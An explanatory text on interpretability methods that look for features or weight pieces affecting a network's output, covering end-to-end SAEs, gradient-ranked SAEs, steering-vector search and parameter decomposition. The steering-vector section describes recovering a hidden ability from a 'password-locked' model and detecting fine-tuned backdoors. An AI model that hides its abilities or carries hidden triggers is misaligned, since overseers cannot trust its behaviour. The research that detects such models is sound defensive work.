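K-means, PCA and ordinary SAEs find directions without running the later layers, so researchers have to test afterwards whether those directions affect the output. Some newer methods run the later layers during the search. They still need no labels for the property of interest, but they favour directions, features or pieces of the weights that change what the network computes next. These methods can therefore give different results for two networks with identical activations at a layer, which an ordinary probe of that layer cannot do.

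In the earlier example, each text had a topic number of 3 or −3 and a sentiment number of 1 or −1. Suppose a dictionary may use only one feature per text. An ordinary SAE should keep topic, because leaving out topic adds a squared error of 9 and leaving out sentiment adds only 1. If the network's output is five times the sentiment number, a method that measures the error at the output will keep sentiment instead, because leaving out topic adds no error there and leaving out sentiment adds 25.

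This only partly solves the problem. The search can find the sentiment direction even if every sports text in the collection is positive and every political text is negative. But the feature will then be active on positive texts about sport, and a researcher who names it from those texts may well call it "sport". The search ensures that the feature affects the output, but the concept it is named after may have no effect.

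### Dictionaries trained through the later layers

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed what an SAE has to get right:

1. They run the model normally and record its probabilities for the next word, y.
2. At one layer, the SAE encodes the activation h as a sparse code z and decodes it as ĥ.
3. They put ĥ in place of h and run the remaining layers, whose weights stay fixed, to get new probabilities ŷ.
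4. They adjust the SAE to reduce KL(ŷ, y) + λ Σ z_j.

The first term replaces the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² and is zero if the two sets of probabilities match. An error in ĥ adds nothing to this term if it has no effect on the output probabilities, but even a tiny error can add a lot if the later layers amplify it.

Braun and colleagues saw a risk that the SAE might reach the right probabilities through computations the model doesn't normally use, such as a transformation in a later layer that ordinary activations never trigger. They therefore trained another version with a third term, which penalises differences between the original and new activations at every later layer.

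The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that do similar damage to its predictions. The model's normal loss is 3.139.

| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

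To account for the same amount of the network's performance, an ordinary SAE needs about two and a half times as many active features as the output-matching one, and the ratio is similar at layers 2 and 10. Ordinary SAEs evidently use many features to represent differences that hardly affect predictions, as one would expect if variance is a poor guide to what the network uses. The comparison favours the output-matching SAEs, because they were trained on almost the same quantity that it holds constant. Braun and colleagues reply that optimising for performance is legitimate because an explanation should account for as much of it as possible. They also found no loss of interpretability in automated scores.

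The worry about unusual routes was justified. With the output-matching SAE in place, activations at later layers were much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE. Training it again from a different random seed also gave quite different features, so many dictionaries can produce the same output. At most a few of those can be close to the features the network uses. The version with the third term largely avoided both problems and kept most of the reduction in active features. Training the new SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training ordinary ones.

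Even this version replaces the whole activation at once, so it measures the combined effect of all the active features. Testing a claim about a single feature still requires intervening on that feature alone.

### Choosing features by their gradient

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept the reconstruction objective and changed which features the SAE may use. They had found that the size of a random change to an activation only weakly predicts its effect on the model's loss. The effects of changes of the same size differed by as much as a factor of 1,000, depending on direction.

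Their method uses the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as the activation moves a very small distance in any direction. Where an ordinary TopK SAE ranks features by their values z_j, the gradient version ranks them by

z_j × (1 + β |d_j · g|)

where d_j is the feature's decoder direction and β sets the weight of the gradient. Olmo and colleagues used a β of 100,000, because the slopes are tiny. In an invented example, feature A has a value of 4 and a slope of 0.00001, so its score is 4 × 2 = 8. Feature B has a value of only 3 but a slope of 0.00004, so its score is 3 × 5 = 15, and the SAE keeps B first. Since only the selected features can help rebuild the activation, training pushes the dictionary towards influential directions.

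To test the features, Olmo and colleagues added each one's direction to activations in GPT-2 small and measured the change in probability of the words that the model's output matrix linked to that direction. The increase was on average more than five times as large as for TopK features, and unrelated words gained less. The strongest features in both dictionaries were about equally strong, but the new dictionary had a higher average because fewer of its features did nothing. Human raters found the two kinds about equally interpretable. However, a feature can reliably promote certain words without playing the role that its description suggests.

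The other comparisons are harder to interpret because the SAE uses the gradient of the loss whenever it selects features, and that gradient depends on the word that actually comes next in the text. Information about the correct next word may therefore influence the selection, which could partly explain why these reconstructions hurt the model's predictions less than TopK reconstructions did. The steering test avoids this problem because it uses only the trained directions.

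A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a unit outputs 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and x is 10. Its output is almost exactly 1, where the curve is nearly flat, so a gradient-based estimate of the fall in output when x is set to zero is about 0.0005. The real fall is about 0.5, roughly a thousand times as much. Olmo and colleagues list a similar limitation, that models may be robust to small disturbances around ordinary activations but sensitive to larger ones.

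Their paper also notes that features from end-to-end SAEs seem to steer models less effectively than features from ordinary SAEs. This is surprising because end-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's output. One proposed explanation is that they do so partly through activations outside the normal range, much as swapping activations can change the output through a dormant pathway.

### Vectors that most disturb later layers

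Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, did without reconstruction altogether. They add a vector v to the activations at an early layer and look for the v that changes a later layer most. In its simplest form, the search maximises

Σ ‖h_t(v) − h_t(0)‖², with ‖v‖ = R

where h_t(v) is the later activation at token t with the vector added, and h_t(0) is the same activation without it. Fixing the length R is essential, since otherwise the search could simply make v enormous. If R is too small, little happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. Searches from different random starting points can end at different vectors, and Mack and Turner hoped that each would bring out a different behaviour.

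They ran the search on Qwen-1.8B, a small Alibaba model, with a single arithmetic prompt. One vector made the model work through problems step by step and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same type from 11 to 63 per cent. The search was not designed to look for reasoning or correct answers. Mack later reported that a faster version raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 3 to 23 per cent in a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

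Mack and Turner argue that later computation must use any direction that has an unusually large effect for its size. In their experience, random vectors of the same length usually change at most the wording of the model's answer, unlike the vectors they found. However, the search can produce activations that no ordinary text would, and a strong response to such an activation shows only that the later layers can respond this way, not that they normally do.

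This is an advantage for some purposes. Mack and Turner also used vectors trained on one ordinary prompt to detect backdoors, behaviours that a model has been fine-tuned to show only when a trigger is present. If an SAE is trained on text without the trigger, nothing in its training would lead it to learn a feature for such a behaviour. Mack and Turner's search failed on subtler backdoors, though.

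A later experiment makes it harder to treat a high-effect vector as the model's own representation. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* started from a vector found in this way and generated hundreds more, all perpendicular to one another, that produced very similar behaviour. No single direction can be close to many of them, because its squared cosine similarities with 800 perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. The typical similarity is therefore at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. Either the model spreads this behaviour over hundreds of dimensions, or it does not normally use most of these vectors to start writing code.

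*Deep causal transcoding*, a follow-up to Mack and Turner's work, trains a small network to imitate how changes at one layer affect a layer about ten or more layers later. The small network's input directions work as steering vectors, and deleting its output directions from the model changes behaviour predictably. The small network therefore describes both what triggers an effect and where the effect appears.

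### Splitting the weights by their effect

The same idea can apply to the weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each weight matrix into a sum of pieces, each of which reads one direction in the incoming activation and writes one direction in the outgoing activation. An earlier method used components that were each as large as the whole network, which took too much memory.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Training combines five penalties:

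- the change in the output when unimportant pieces are scaled down at random
- the change in the output when an adversarial search scales them down in the most damaging way it can find
- the total importance of all pieces
- an extra charge for pieces that are important often, which discourages one piece from doing several unrelated jobs
- the part of the original weights that the pieces leave out

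Removing any combination of the unimportant pieces, not just all of them together, must leave the output unchanged. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both has no effect, but removing either one alone changes the output, so both count as important.

This rule also guards against memorisation. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a useless decomposition that works as a lookup table, with a separate set of weights for every training text. Each set gives the right output for its own text and counts as unimportant everywhere else. This decomposition would reproduce every training output with one component at a time, but it would fail the rule because leaving some of the other components switched on would ruin the output. In practice, the number of components in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers increased the number available eightfold.

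The main decomposition used about 10,000 pieces overall and an average of 205 per token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different pieces switched on. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted text equally well.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of original training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100 |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4 |
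| Unimportant pieces scaled down at random | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

The short description therefore loses a good deal of what the model learned late in training. It also fails under a longer search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so some of these combinations are clearly essential. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can exploit random noise in unused parts of the network, but they aren't sure how much robustness is enough.

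The paper's best evidence that a piece plays the role it is named for comes from separate tests. Two pieces in the second layer, each spread across several attention heads, seemed to direct attention to recent tokens. Removing one of them greatly reduced that attention, while removing other pieces from the same matrix had little effect. In another test, editing a piece involved in completing emoticons made the model favour ":o", but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects.

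Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their decomposition with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. For a given loss, the decomposition used fewer active elements than transcoders trained on each layer separately. This advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective, so much of the advantage probably came from training on the output, as with end-to-end SAEs. However, the transcoders overfit more to whichever objective they were trained on.

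A weight matrix can be split in many ways, and the weights alone don't determine which is right. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) links each piece to the activation features it reads or writes, such as those of an SAE, and prefers pieces linked to only a few features. It defines these links by causal effect but optimizes a structural substitute, so the links it finds need to be tested by intervention. They also depend on the quality of the SAE.

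### Which effects count

The results of these searches depend partly on how change is measured. Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 0.5, "blue" 0.4 and "green" 0.1, and the next word is in fact "red". A feature that swaps the probabilities of "blue" and "green" has no effect on the loss that Olmo and colleagues use, since "red" still has 0.5, but the divergence that Braun and colleagues use would be large. Mack and Turner measure change at a later layer, before the output, so their search can select a disturbance that never affects the output.

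The result also depends on the choice of texts. A feature that changes the output by 5 units of divergence on one token in a million adds 0.000005 to the average, while one that changes it by 0.01 on every token adds 2,000 times as much. An end-to-end SAE with limited capacity will keep the second feature over the first, even if the first controls a rare behaviour the researcher cares about. Searching on a few chosen prompts avoids this problem, but the result may hold only for similar prompts.

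A researcher could instead measure a single behaviour, such as the probability that the model refuses a request. This would focus the search on the relevant part of the output, but would also make the method more like DAS, which can produce an effect even in an untrained network.
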